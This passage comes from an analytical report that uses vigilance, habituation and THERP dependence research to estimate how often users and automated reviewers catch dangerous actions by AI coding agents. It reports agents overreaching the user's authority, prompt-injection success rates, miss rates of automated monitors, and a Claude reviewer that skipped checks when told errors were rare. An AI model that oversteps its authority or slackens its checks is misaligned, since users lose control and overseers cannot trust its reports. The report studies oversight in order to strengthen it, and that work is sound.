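| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Misses tripled while d′ stayed the same. People raised their threshold by about three quarters as much as the formula predicts for a drop in prevalence from 50 to 2 per cent.

Another ten people could press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer. They missed 27 per cent of the rarest targets before corrections and 10 per cent after, the same rate as when tools appeared in a tenth of displays. Many of the original misses were therefore slips by people who had seen the tool but pressed the usual key too soon. A coding agent normally runs a command as soon as the user approves it, so a user who notices the danger a second later may be too late to stop it.

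*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large rise in people's threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare, but no reliable change in their sensitivity. The shift was no smaller among professional screeners and radiologists than among novices. The average may be too high, because small studies tended to report more extreme effects and fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include.

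Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in breast cancer screening. The researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* (2013). When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. The higher miss rate occurred in normal clinical work, with patients' lives at stake, so high stakes did not cancel the effect.

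Laboratory work on incentives supports this. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards for finding a target reduced the effect of its rarity, but prevalence influenced search more than reward did when the two conflicted.

The rarity of each type of danger may matter, as well as the rarity of danger overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a smartphone game about airport security in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A developer who sometimes sees an agent try to delete too much may become good at spotting deletions and still miss the first attempt to upload a password.

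Baggage screeners show a similar effect in training. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which screeners checked several sets of bags with few banned objects and one set with many. They were better at detecting the objects in the set with many, and they stayed better when threats became rare again. This is one reason airports project images of fictional threats onto real bags, a form of seeded test. But such practice works partly by lowering the screeners' threshold for reporting a threat. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and the only one that improved detection, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

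### Whether reviewers get feedback

The effect of rarity can reverse when people don't find out whether they were right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the range dropped from 50 to 10 per cent. People who received feedback on each answer then called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue, while those who received none called more of them blue, as if they were widening the category to keep finding examples.

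If approval prompts worked like this, a user who hadn't seen a bad command for weeks might become more suspicious and start refusing borderline ones. But people seem to respond differently in search tasks. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found three times as many misses at low prevalence, though they told participants how common the targets would be. Caruso and colleagues found a smaller shift without feedback, but in the same direction.

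Approval prompts also give lopsided feedback. A user who wrongly refuses a command soon finds out because the task stalls, but one who wrongly approves an upload of passwords may never find out, and the work continues normally. Most approvals also lead to visible success. People would learn from this to refuse less often, so an assessor should assume that users catch a smaller share of harmful actions when those actions are rare, unless a test of the actual prompts shows otherwise.

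### Correcting a catch rate for rarity

One way to make the correction is to convert each catch rate to a point on a standard bell curve. A catch rate of 93 per cent becomes 1.48, because 93 per cent of the area under the curve lies below that point, and 70 per cent becomes 0.52. Rarity therefore lowered the catch rate of Wolfe's first observers by about 0.95 on this scale. The same calculation gives drops of 0.79 for Fleck and Mitroff's uncorrected group and 0.65 for the radiologists.

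Yan's participants refused 60 per cent of the overreaching actions, which corresponds to a z-score of 0.25. Subtracting 0.65 to 0.95 gives −0.40 to −0.70, or a catch rate of about 24 to 35 per cent. This range is a better estimate than 60 per cent for an agent that asks lay users about occasional actions in plain language. With perfect coverage and a perfect stopping rate, the risk reduction factor would be 1.3 to 1.5 instead of 2.5.

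The formula gives a much larger correction. Yan's participants also refused about 6 per cent of the required actions, so their d′ was about 1.8. If prevalence fell from 39 to 1 per cent and they moved their threshold by exactly the amount the formula gives, weighing the two mistakes as before, they would catch only 2 per cent of overreach. Rarity has more effect at a low d′ because weak evidence can't outweigh a strong expectation that the request is safe. Nobody has tested whether people answering approval prompts adjust that far. The search experiments make a complete collapse in detection unlikely, but their targets were easier to distinguish than most overreach, so the true catch rate could well be below 24 per cent.

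### Long watches and failing attention

Research on how time spent watching affects detection began with military and industrial lookouts. In 1948, Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which observers watched a clock-like device whose hand moved in regular steps, and had to report when it occasionally jumped a double step. Detection declined after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate recount in *The vigilance decrement* (2025) that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

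Researchers have disagreed for 60 years about what changes during a watch. People may become less able to tell signals from other events, or they may become more reluctant to report a signal. Their attention may also lapse for short periods. These explanations lead to different corrections. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a falling detection rate alone isn't enough to tell the first two apart.

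Studies in the 1960s and 1970s mostly found that the threshold rose. A 1977 review by John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that the rise often explained the whole decline. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20 per cent. For the reviewer in the table with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1.34, a loss of that size would lower d′ to 1.6 and raise the miss rate from 26 to 40 per cent.

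In 1995, See and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity declined in the great majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. This figure is relative to the statistical noise in each experiment, so an assessor can't subtract it from d′. The tasks most like reviewing an agent's command are probably those where people compare symbols or text with a standard held in memory. Only 8 of the 138 conditions were of this type, with average effects of 0.76 for fast tasks and 0.78 for slow ones.

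Thomson and colleagues later argued that such declines could be an artefact. Suppose a reviewer becomes more reluctant to refuse, so that catches fall from 58 to 38 per cent and false refusals from 2.6 to 0.5 per 1,000 safe requests, while sensitivity stays at 3. A test with only 100 safe requests will probably record no false refusals in either period, so an analyst would see only the fall in catches and conclude that sensitivity had dropped. To avoid this, they asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and included some words for other animals, which attracted more false alarms. When they analysed only the targets and these similar words, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the change in threshold remained.

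Klein and Feltmate think it is wrong to reject every finding of lost sensitivity on this basis. One later analysis found lower sensitivity, a higher threshold and more lapses together. But when researchers applied the same method to a large dataset that had seemed to show falling sensitivity, the evidence pointed to lapses instead.

Lapses in attention may also explain much of why people miss rare targets more often. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between targets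 that appeared 10 per cent of the time and those that appeared 50 per cent of the time. The result depends on people's own reports of their thoughts, and dangerous agent actions are probably much rarer than 10 per cent.

### A correction for lapses

If a reviewer answers some prompts without taking them in, and approves all of those, then:

catch rate = (1 − lapse rate) × catch rate when attentive

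A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of dangerous actions when attentive, but pays attention to only half of the prompts, will catch 30 per cent overall. Making the danger more obvious can raise the attentive catch rate to 100 per cent, but the overall rate cannot exceed 50 per cent unless the reviewer reads more of the prompts.

Lapses are the more plausible explanation for why Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If they refused 3 per cent of safe prompts, their d′ was only about 0.8. A d′ that low would normally mean that dangerous and safe commands looked much alike, but these commands were clearly dangerous, so most testers probably didn't read them or didn't care what happened in a test environment.

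The fall from 17 to 5 per cent over a session could also reflect a rising lapse rate, unless it occurred because careless testers reached the later prompts sooner. If testers' catch rate when paying attention stayed the same, the share of prompts they took in would have fallen by about 70 per cent.

### Repeated warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they have met many times. Unlike the effect of rarity, it can occur even when every warning is justified, because it depends on the warnings looking alike.

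Habituation can set in quickly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* (2021) cites a study in which the time people spent attending to a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Brain scans also show that the brain's response to an image weakens as the image repeats, an effect that Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues describe and study with security warnings in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020).

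Neither result proves that people make worse decisions. Someone who has already read a warning doesn't need to spend another 15 seconds on it. Approval prompts are different because the command changes while the rest of the prompt stays the same. At 240 words a minute, a 25-word prompt takes about 6 seconds to read, so a user who answers within 2 seconds has at best recognised its general form. After excluding commands short enough to read at a glance, an assessor can use the share of such answers in the product's logs as a rough estimate of the lapse rate.

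Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed mobile apps that displayed permission warnings. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) reports that people heeded the repeated warnings substantially less as the weeks passed.

Habituation doesn't make every warning useless, however. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) covers more than 25 million warnings shown during normal use of Firefox and Chrome. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of the warnings about malware and phishing, and Chrome users past about a quarter. But Chrome users continued past 70 per cent of warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appear when a legitimate site is misconfigured.

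The malware and phishing figures look much better than the results for routine agent prompts. Like a plant alarm, those warnings appear only when something already looks wrong, and a user loses little by leaving the page, whereas refusing an approval prompt interrupts work the user asked for. The certificate warnings are therefore the closer comparison, although continuing past one is often reasonable and so isn't necessarily a miss.

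### When overriding an alert is correct

Hospitals have the same difficulty with software that warns doctors about drug allergies, interactions and doses. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts. These figures alone do not establish that doctors ignore most warnings of danger.

Nanji and colleagues (2014) also checked whether overrides were justified. In their study of outpatient prescriptions, clinicians overrode 53 per cent of about 157,000 alerts, and reviewers judged about 53 per cent of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 12 per cent for alerts about patients with poor kidney function to 92 per cent for allergy alerts. For example, a doctor might override an allergy alert because the patient has taken the drug safely before.

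Counting every override as a miss would therefore greatly overstate the failure rate for allergy alerts, but only slightly for kidney alerts. Still, the kidney alerts show that doctors do override warnings they should follow. This may be partly because doctors see so many unnecessary alerts that they learn an alert seldom matters, but we can't tell from the override rates whether habituation, time pressure or disagreement with the advice was responsible.

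A user who approves 200 harmless commands in a row is right every time, but may then approve command 201 out of habit.

### Trust in a reliable system

People also check less when a system has behaved consistently. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the person was supposed to catch. After about 20 minutes, people caught far fewer of these missed faults if the system's reliability had stayed constant than if it had alternated between high and low.

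People detected the failures well in both cases when monitoring was their only task. This is some of the best support for the idea that interruption lowered the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. It also suggests that approving an agent's actions in the middle of other work is a poor way to catch its errors, even for someone who would catch them in a dedicated review.

Frequent failures gave people in that experiment a reason to stay alert. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) later tested a single failure per session, which is closer to what users of a reliable agent face. People doing several tasks at once were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues found more hidden defects directly after a visible failure, possibly because that failure made them more alert.

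Relying on a good agent can be reasonable. If an agent is right 999 times in 1,000, a user who checks every action in detail will spend most of that time confirming that nothing is wrong. But users who skip checks to save time catch fewer errors, and an assessor can't assume that the approval step includes checks users have good reason to skip.

### Watching a display and answering a prompt

Most vigilance experiments use brief signals that observers miss if they look away, whereas an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out the same difference for medical and baggage screening, where images stay until the viewer moves on. Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist who reviewed the early research, concluded that detection did not decline over time when signals remained visible. The classic half-hour decline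 may therefore not apply to approval prompts.

Doing nothing also has different consequences for a lookout and a reviewer. A lookout who falls asleep misses the signal, but a dangerous command doesn't run until the reviewer approves it. The lapses that matter are therefore those in which the reviewer keeps approving commands without paying attention.

The Sustained Attention to Response Task, which Klein and Feltmate also describe, is a closer laboratory match. People see a stream of digits and press a key for every one except a chosen digit, such as 3. The 3s are easy to recognise, but people still press the key for some of them because pressing has become automatic. Some researchers consider the task too easy to be a proper test of vigilance. Its ease makes it more relevant to approvals, because it shows that people can give the routine answer to something they would recognise at once if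 they were paying attention.

The effect of rarity applies to approval prompts better than the effect of time on task does. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, each display stayed on screen until the person pressed a key to answer, yet people still missed targets much more often when they were rare. People spent less than 3 seconds on each display on average, which is more like a user clicking through routine prompts than a manager considering one large payment. Habituation and trust in reliable automation should also apply to approval prompts, since both depend on experience with the system and not on how long a signal lasts.

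### Avoiding double corrections

The effects overlap, so subtracting all of them would count some misses twice. Observers often begin a watch expecting more signals than they will see, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 studies cited by Klein and Feltmate found that this adjustment explained much of the rise over time in the threshold for reporting a signal. In such cases, the decline over a session is a gradual effect of rarity. Mind wandering is likewise part of both the rarity effect and the time-on-task effect.

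Anthropic's 14 per cent and the 5 per cent for long sessions need no further correction for a coding agent that prompts often, because both figures already include the effects of rare events, repeated prompts and divided attention.

Yan's 60 per cent catch rate needs correcting for rarity, which lowers it to 24 to 35 per cent. The assessor can use that range if the agent asks for approval only a few times a week, but at 40 times a day the assessor also needs to allow for lapses, because Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts. If users answered half of the prompts too quickly to have read them, the catch rate would fall to 12 to 17 per cent.

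The handbook values for checkers are harder to correct. Swain and Guttmann intended them for working plants, where errors are uncommon, so these values probably include part of the effect of rarity. The full correction would lower a clerk's catch rate from 90 per cent to between 63 and 74 per cent. For a clerk who compares every payment with its invoice, 74 per cent is a reasonable cautious value. The lapse formula can then account for payments the clerk approves without looking.

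## Dependence between the agent, the reviewer and other checks

Two clerks who each catch 74 per cent of bad payments, checking in turn, will together miss about 7 per cent (0.26 × 0.26) only if the second is as good at catching the payments the first missed as at catching bad payments in general. If the first clerk missed some because the invoices were forged, the second will probably miss most of those too.

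Dependence is how much more likely one check is to fail when another check, or the original worker, has failed. It can arise between two people, between a person and an automated reviewer, or between an agent and the person who approves its actions.

### When to multiply miss rates

For any two checks:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses after the first has missed

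If the checks fail independently, the last term is the second check's usual miss rate, so an assessor can multiply the two usual rates.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, criticises a laboratory safety benchmark that treats AI models as unsafe if they identify fewer than 70 per cent of hazards. Radpour argues that such a model can still be useful as a second check. If a researcher spots 80 per cent of hazards, a model spots 70 per cent, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. For a tired researcher who spots only half, the model would cut the misses from 50 to 15 per cent.

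Radpour expects the researcher's and the model's errors to be largely independent because a model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. That is plausible for hazards a person overlooks through inattention, but less so for hazards that look harmless to both. Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors, such as when people defer to a model that is wrong, are the most dangerous, but leaves them out of the calculation. The calculation also assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning. If the researcher ignored half of them, the pair would miss 13 per cent of hazards.

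Measured gains can be much smaller. Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. Therefore, 12 of every 22 errors remained, a conditional miss rate of 55 per cent.

### The THERP equations

Human reliability analysts often account for dependence with five equations from THERP. In these equations, *N* is the miss rate a check would have if it were independent of the earlier failure.

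| Dependence | Miss rate after an earlier failure | Miss rate if *N* = 0.1 | Catch rate if *N* = 0.1 | Largest possible risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 90% | No limit |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 85.5% | 20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.229 | 77% | 7 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 45% | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five into one equation, where *a* is the degree of dependence:

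miss rate after an earlier failure = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *N*

Low dependence removes a twentieth of the check's catch rate, moderate dependence removes a seventh, high dependence removes half, and complete dependence removes all of it.

The last column of the table follows from this. Under high dependence, even a checker who never makes an independent mistake misses half of what the first check missed, so adding that checker can at most halve the risk. An assessor who has chosen "high" therefore gains little from a more careful second checker and would do better to make the two checks less alike.

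In Radpour's example, the researcher and the model together would miss 6.7 per cent of hazards under low dependence, 8 per cent under moderate and 13 per cent under high.

### Choosing a level for an agent approval

The same equations apply to a single reviewer, because the agent's dangerous proposal is already the first failure. Choosing the level of dependence is the difficult part. *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA* (Whaley, Boring and colleagues, 2007) reproduces the SPAR-H table for this. The analyst records whether the two tasks had the same crew, whether they were close in time, whether they were in the same location and whether the second lacked new cues. A reviewer is a different party from the agent, but usually answers soon afterwards, on the same screen and without new information. In the table, that combination gives moderate dependence, which would lower a 90 per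 cent catch rate to 77 per cent.

Whaley and colleagues warn against applying the table rigidly. Two actions by the same people in the same place can be independent if they belong to unrelated tasks. Different crews can also repeat an error years apart if they share a false belief about what is normal. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, trace dependence to a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one task to the next. In an approval step, whether such a misunderstanding passes from the agent to the reviewer depends mainly on where reviewers get their information, what they already believe and how far they trust the agent.

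A reviewer who relies on the agent's own description is likely to repeat its mistake. If an agent has confused shared branches with private ones, it may describe the command as "deleting your old branches", which gives the reviewer no hint of the problem. Anthropic found a similar effect in its automated reviewer, which did worse on a test set of overreaching actions when it could also see the agent's messages and tool outputs. Anthropic thinks this is partly because the agent's framing influenced the decision. The automated reviewer missed the fewest overreaching actions when Anthropic also hid the user's messages, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

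Checks are less likely to fail together when they rely on independent evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) describes payment checks in which each monitor reads a different record, such as the invoice or the supplier's portal, so a forged document misleads only the monitor that reads it.

A reviewer may also share an agent's mistaken assumption without having read the agent's description. Whaley and Kelly distinguish slips, where a person understands the situation but does the wrong thing, from mistakes, where the person misunderstands the situation. Only a mistake makes the next error more likely. If an agent types the wrong folder name and the user knows the right one, the user's check is close to independent. If both believe that a production database is a test copy, the user will approve deleting it however carefully they read the command.

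New information can remove the dependence if it is strong enough to change the reviewer's mind. Whaley and Kelly analyze a reactor that is losing coolant during a shutdown. Operators might at first disbelieve the falling level on their instruments, but if it kept falling, the pumps would begin to malfunction and set off alarms, leaving little doubt about the cause. Whaley and Kelly therefore assign zero dependence between failing to diagnose the leak and failing to add water later. For the production database, a preview listing 40,000 live customer accounts might have the same effect, but a generic "Are you sure?" would add no information.

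The third source of dependence is trust based on past success. SPAR-H has a special rule for people who check work in sequence. Whaley and Kelly limit this rule to cases where the checker is effectively standing over the worker's shoulder and the relationship between the two affects the check. They give the example of a checker who knows and trusts the worker and doesn't use a form. A developer approving commands from an agent that has been right all afternoon is in much the same position.

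Under the SPAR-H rule, dependence is at least moderate for the third failure in a sequence and at least high for the fourth, unless the analyst documents a compelling reason for a lower level. Suppose an agent's dangerous payment must pass an automated reviewer, a clerk and a manager, each with a basic miss rate of 0.1. If the three checks were independent, their combined miss rate would be 0.001, and they would reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. But the agent's error is the first failure, so a miss by the clerk is the third and a miss by the manager is the fourth. With the minimum dependence levels for these two and zero dependence for the automated reviewer, the combined miss rate is 0.1 × 0.229 × 0.55 = 0.013, and the checks reduce the risk by a factor of about 80.

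The levels below are judgements based on this guidance, and nobody has tested them on agent approvals.

| Approval | Reasonable level | Catch rate if *N* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk compares a payment with an invoice obtained separately from the agent | Zero to low | 85.5–90% |
| A developer reads the command and a software-generated list of what it will affect | Low to moderate | 77–85.5% |
| A user reads mainly the agent's summary | High | 45% |
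| A user shares the false belief that led to the action and sees nothing to contradict it | Complete | 0% |

Whaley and Kelly also advise against adjusting for dependence when the error rate already reflects the cause of that dependence. For example, Anthropic's 14 per cent catch rate already includes the effect of any trust the testers built up during the session, so an assessor shouldn't reduce it again for trust. The rate doesn't include the effect of a shared mistake, because the dangerous commands did not come from the agent's own reasoning.

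### Joint failures in Anthropic's experiment

The experiment with 1,053 paid testers allows a direct estimate of dependence, because a person and an automated reviewer each judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic reports how many commands each caught and how many only one caught, which is enough to work out how many both caught and how many both missed.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
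|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People refused 13.6 per cent of all the commands but only 6 of the 116 that the automated reviewer missed, or 5.2 per cent (95 per cent interval about 2 to 11). If people's misses had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 100 experiments.

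The automated reviewer alone missed 11.0 per cent of the commands. Adding a person who could also refuse them would have lowered this to 10.4 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if the checks were independent. Both improvements are small, mainly because people caught so few of the commands. Dependence between the checks removed more than half of the improvement a person could have made.

Humans missed 110 of the 116 cases that the automated reviewer had missed, a rate of 0.948. With an overall human miss rate (*N*) of 0.864, THERP gives 0.884 for moderate dependence and 0.932 for high dependence, so the observed rate is slightly above the high level. Yang and Park's equation gives a degree of dependence of 62 per cent, but the uncertainty in the human catch rate of 5.2 per cent (6 of 116) alone allows anything from about 20 to 82 per cent. An assessor can use the result to support "high"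 as a starting point, but it does not confirm the 50 per cent degree of dependence that THERP assigns to that level.

A likely cause of this dependence is that some commands were harder for both people and the automated reviewer to recognise. It can't have come from people trusting the reviewer, since the reviewer judged the commands separately. Suppose 80 per cent of the commands were easier, and people caught 16.5 per cent of these while the automated reviewer caught 97 per cent. For the harder 20 per cent, suppose the rates were 2 and 57 per cent. Even if the two checks were independent within each group, people would catch 13.6 per cent of all commands but 5.2 per cent of those the automated reviewer missed, almost exactly as in the experiment.

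People using a product might also be less careful than the testers if they knew that an automated reviewer had already checked each command. The earlier check would make dangerous commands rarer, too. If 1 request in 100 is dangerous and the automated reviewer blocks 89 per cent of those, only about 1 in 900 of the requests that reach the person is dangerous. That rarity would probably reduce the catch rate further. But if the product asked for approval only occasionally, people might read the prompts more carefully than the testers did.

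### Objections to the equations

Yang and Park point out that the degrees of dependence in THERP have no documented technical basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the degree of dependence between pairs of actions by students starting up a simulated nuclear reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. Much of that range could be noise, because each estimate relied on an assumed basic error rate of 0.001 and on only one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions failed. In a preliminary analysis, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different parts of the display. This weakly supports showing a reviewer evidence in a separate view from the one the agent used.

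Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, object that the equations can conflict with the laws of probability. They prove that the same dependence level can't apply in both directions unless the two failure rates are equal. In Anthropic's counts, for example, the human catch rate fell from 13.6 to 5.2 per cent after the automated reviewer missed a command, which is a stronger dependence than the "high" level. After a person missed a command, the automated reviewer's catch rate fell only from 89.0 to 87.9 per cent, which is weaker than the "low" level. An assessor therefore has to choose a level for the check they are adding, because one that fits a person behind an automated reviewer may be wrong for the reverse order.

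The equations can also produce impossible values. If an automated reviewer misses 70 per cent of a set of dangerous actions and a person misses 40 per cent of the same set, the person can't miss more than 0.4/0.7, or 57 per cent, of those the automated reviewer missed. The equation for high dependence gives 70 per cent. Yang and Park avoid the contradiction by defining *N* as an error rate free of any dependence, but few experiments measure such a rate. When joint counts exist, it is better to calculate the conditional rate directly from them.

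Dependence can also be negative, meaning that one failure makes the next less likely. Herberger and Boring give the example of an operator who fails to start one pump and is then more likely to start the next correctly. THERP has no equation for negative dependence. Dissanayake and colleagues may have observed it in programmers, who found more hidden defects directly after a visible failure.

People and models may also notice different problems. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to behave. Formatting accounted for 19.0 per cent of AI comments and 2.8 per cent of human ones, while missing content accounted for 5.4 per cent of AI comments and 24.6 per cent of human ones. In 109 of the 139 cases where both reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. When three AI reviewers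 examined changes on which people had raised 1,912 valid concerns, none reproduced more than 3.9 per cent of them.

These results are a good argument against assuming that dependence is high whenever a person is paired with a model. But the second test started from concerns that people had already found, so it couldn't measure how many problems the people and the model both missed. Someone reviewing a whole file also has much more time to think than someone answering a permission prompt.

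Newer NRC guidance addresses the lack of explanation in THERP. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, tell analysts to identify how the first failure changes the conditions for the second task. The analyst first looks for connections through systems, location, personnel, timing or procedures. If there are none, the failures are independent. Otherwise, the analyst can make a quick estimate or recalculate the error rate in detail.

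Their method covers three types of dependence, all of which could affect approvals. A failure in one task may make the next task harder, as when an agent overwrites a log that the reviewer needs. The same mistaken understanding or faulty procedure may affect both tasks. The tasks may also compete for resources, as when one person must answer prompts from six agents at once.

For the quick estimate, each applicable cause has its own probability *d* of making the second task fail:

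miss rate = 1 − (1 − *N*) × (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × …

With one cause, this equation is the same as Yang and Park's. Its advantage is that the assessor has to name each cause, and can drop it from the calculation if a later change to the product removes it. The method gives no credit for an earlier success, so it also ignores negative dependence.

### Minimum values for several checks

Some analysts also set a minimum on the combined probability of several human failures. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) reports that NRC guidance suggests a minimum of about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst can justify a lower value, because events missing from the model, such as a heart attack in the control room, could make several actions fail together. Later guidance sometimes uses 1 in a million. Presley and colleagues say neither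 number has a particular technical basis.

They also object to applying a minimum everywhere because it can make an accident with two chances of recovery look as likely as one with five. It can also count the same heart attack several times, once for each accident sequence it affects. They recommend calculating the risk without the minimum, then testing whether adding it would change the decision. If it would, the analyst should examine the relevant sequences in detail.

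These minimums are too low to affect most estimates for approval steps, where a single reviewer may miss a tenth of dangerous actions or far more. But the reasoning still applies. If a software fault lets 1 per cent of dangerous actions run before anyone answers the prompt, no number of reviewers can reduce the risk by more than a factor of 100. An assessor can check whether such common causes matter by adding a plausible probability for them to the estimate and seeing whether the decision changes.

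### Reduced effort when people share a check

People may put less effort into a task when someone else is also responsible for the result, an effect psychologists call social loafing. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether this happens when the other worker is a robot. They asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others saw boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects, and had to correct any errors. The robot made no errors in the first three quarters of the session, but then missed 5 of the last 24 defects.

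People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. The miss rate therefore rose from about 15 to 34 per cent, a degree of dependence of 22 per cent, which is between moderate and high. Both groups had to find the same defects, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap, though they might in Anthropic's experiment. The evidence is still fairly weak because the groups were small. The test statistic implies that chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 7 per cent of the time.

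Both groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about the same area, and reported trying hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot looked at the images but processed them less attentively. If so, a company can't rule out this effect in an approval step by checking that reviewers opened every file and spent enough time on it.

Cymek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from 2022 in which two people checked chemical products in turn. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more defects than people working alone. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), two people who monitored a system together performed no better as a team than one person alone. The second person helped only when participants expected feedback on their own performance. A company that requires two approvals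 should therefore record and test each approver separately.

Automated reviewers can reduce their effort too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked AI-written financial briefs and could look up the original figures. When the prompt gave an error rate of 2 per cent, about three quarters of the reviews included no lookups. The model switched to thorough checking at a stated rate somewhere between 2 and 5 per cent, and 96 per cent of all reviews included either no lookups or all nine. Where the model checked, it caught every planted error. This was one model following a stated error rate, so the result may not apply to other automated reviewers. But a company that tells a reviewing model how reliable its agent is could unintentionally create dependence between the two.

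### Miss rates of automated reviewers

Automated reviewers' miss rates vary widely with the kind of action in the test.

| Automated reviewer | Test | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real overreaching actions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Dangerous commands in the 1,053-tester experiment | 11% |
| Claude Code | Synthetic attacks, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |
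| Claude Code | Actions following deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% overall; 70% of those it reviewed |
| Codex | Synthetic overreaching actions | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

The Codex figures and all but one of the Claude Code figures come from the vendors' own publications. The 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 actions, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 9 to 30 per cent. The fall from 12 to 7 per cent followed two weeks of tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks before making its improvements, but Apollo withheld others for the final test. Of the withheld attacks, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught.

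Tests of a whole product can make an automated reviewer look better than it is. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models tested with the automated reviewer. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without any approval checks, so the agents resisted nearly all the attacks without the reviewer's help. For Codex, the success rate was 19.03 per cent with full access and 5.83 per cent with automated review, which gives the reviewer a credit of 0.69 for those attacks. OpenAI updated its automated reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current figure may differ.

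The worst result is in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), where Claude Code's automated reviewer failed to stop 81.0 per cent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority (95 per cent interval 73.8 to 87.4). The paper's benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for software operations work. Each request makes the user's aim clear but doesn't fully specify the target, the possible extent of the damage or the acceptable risk.

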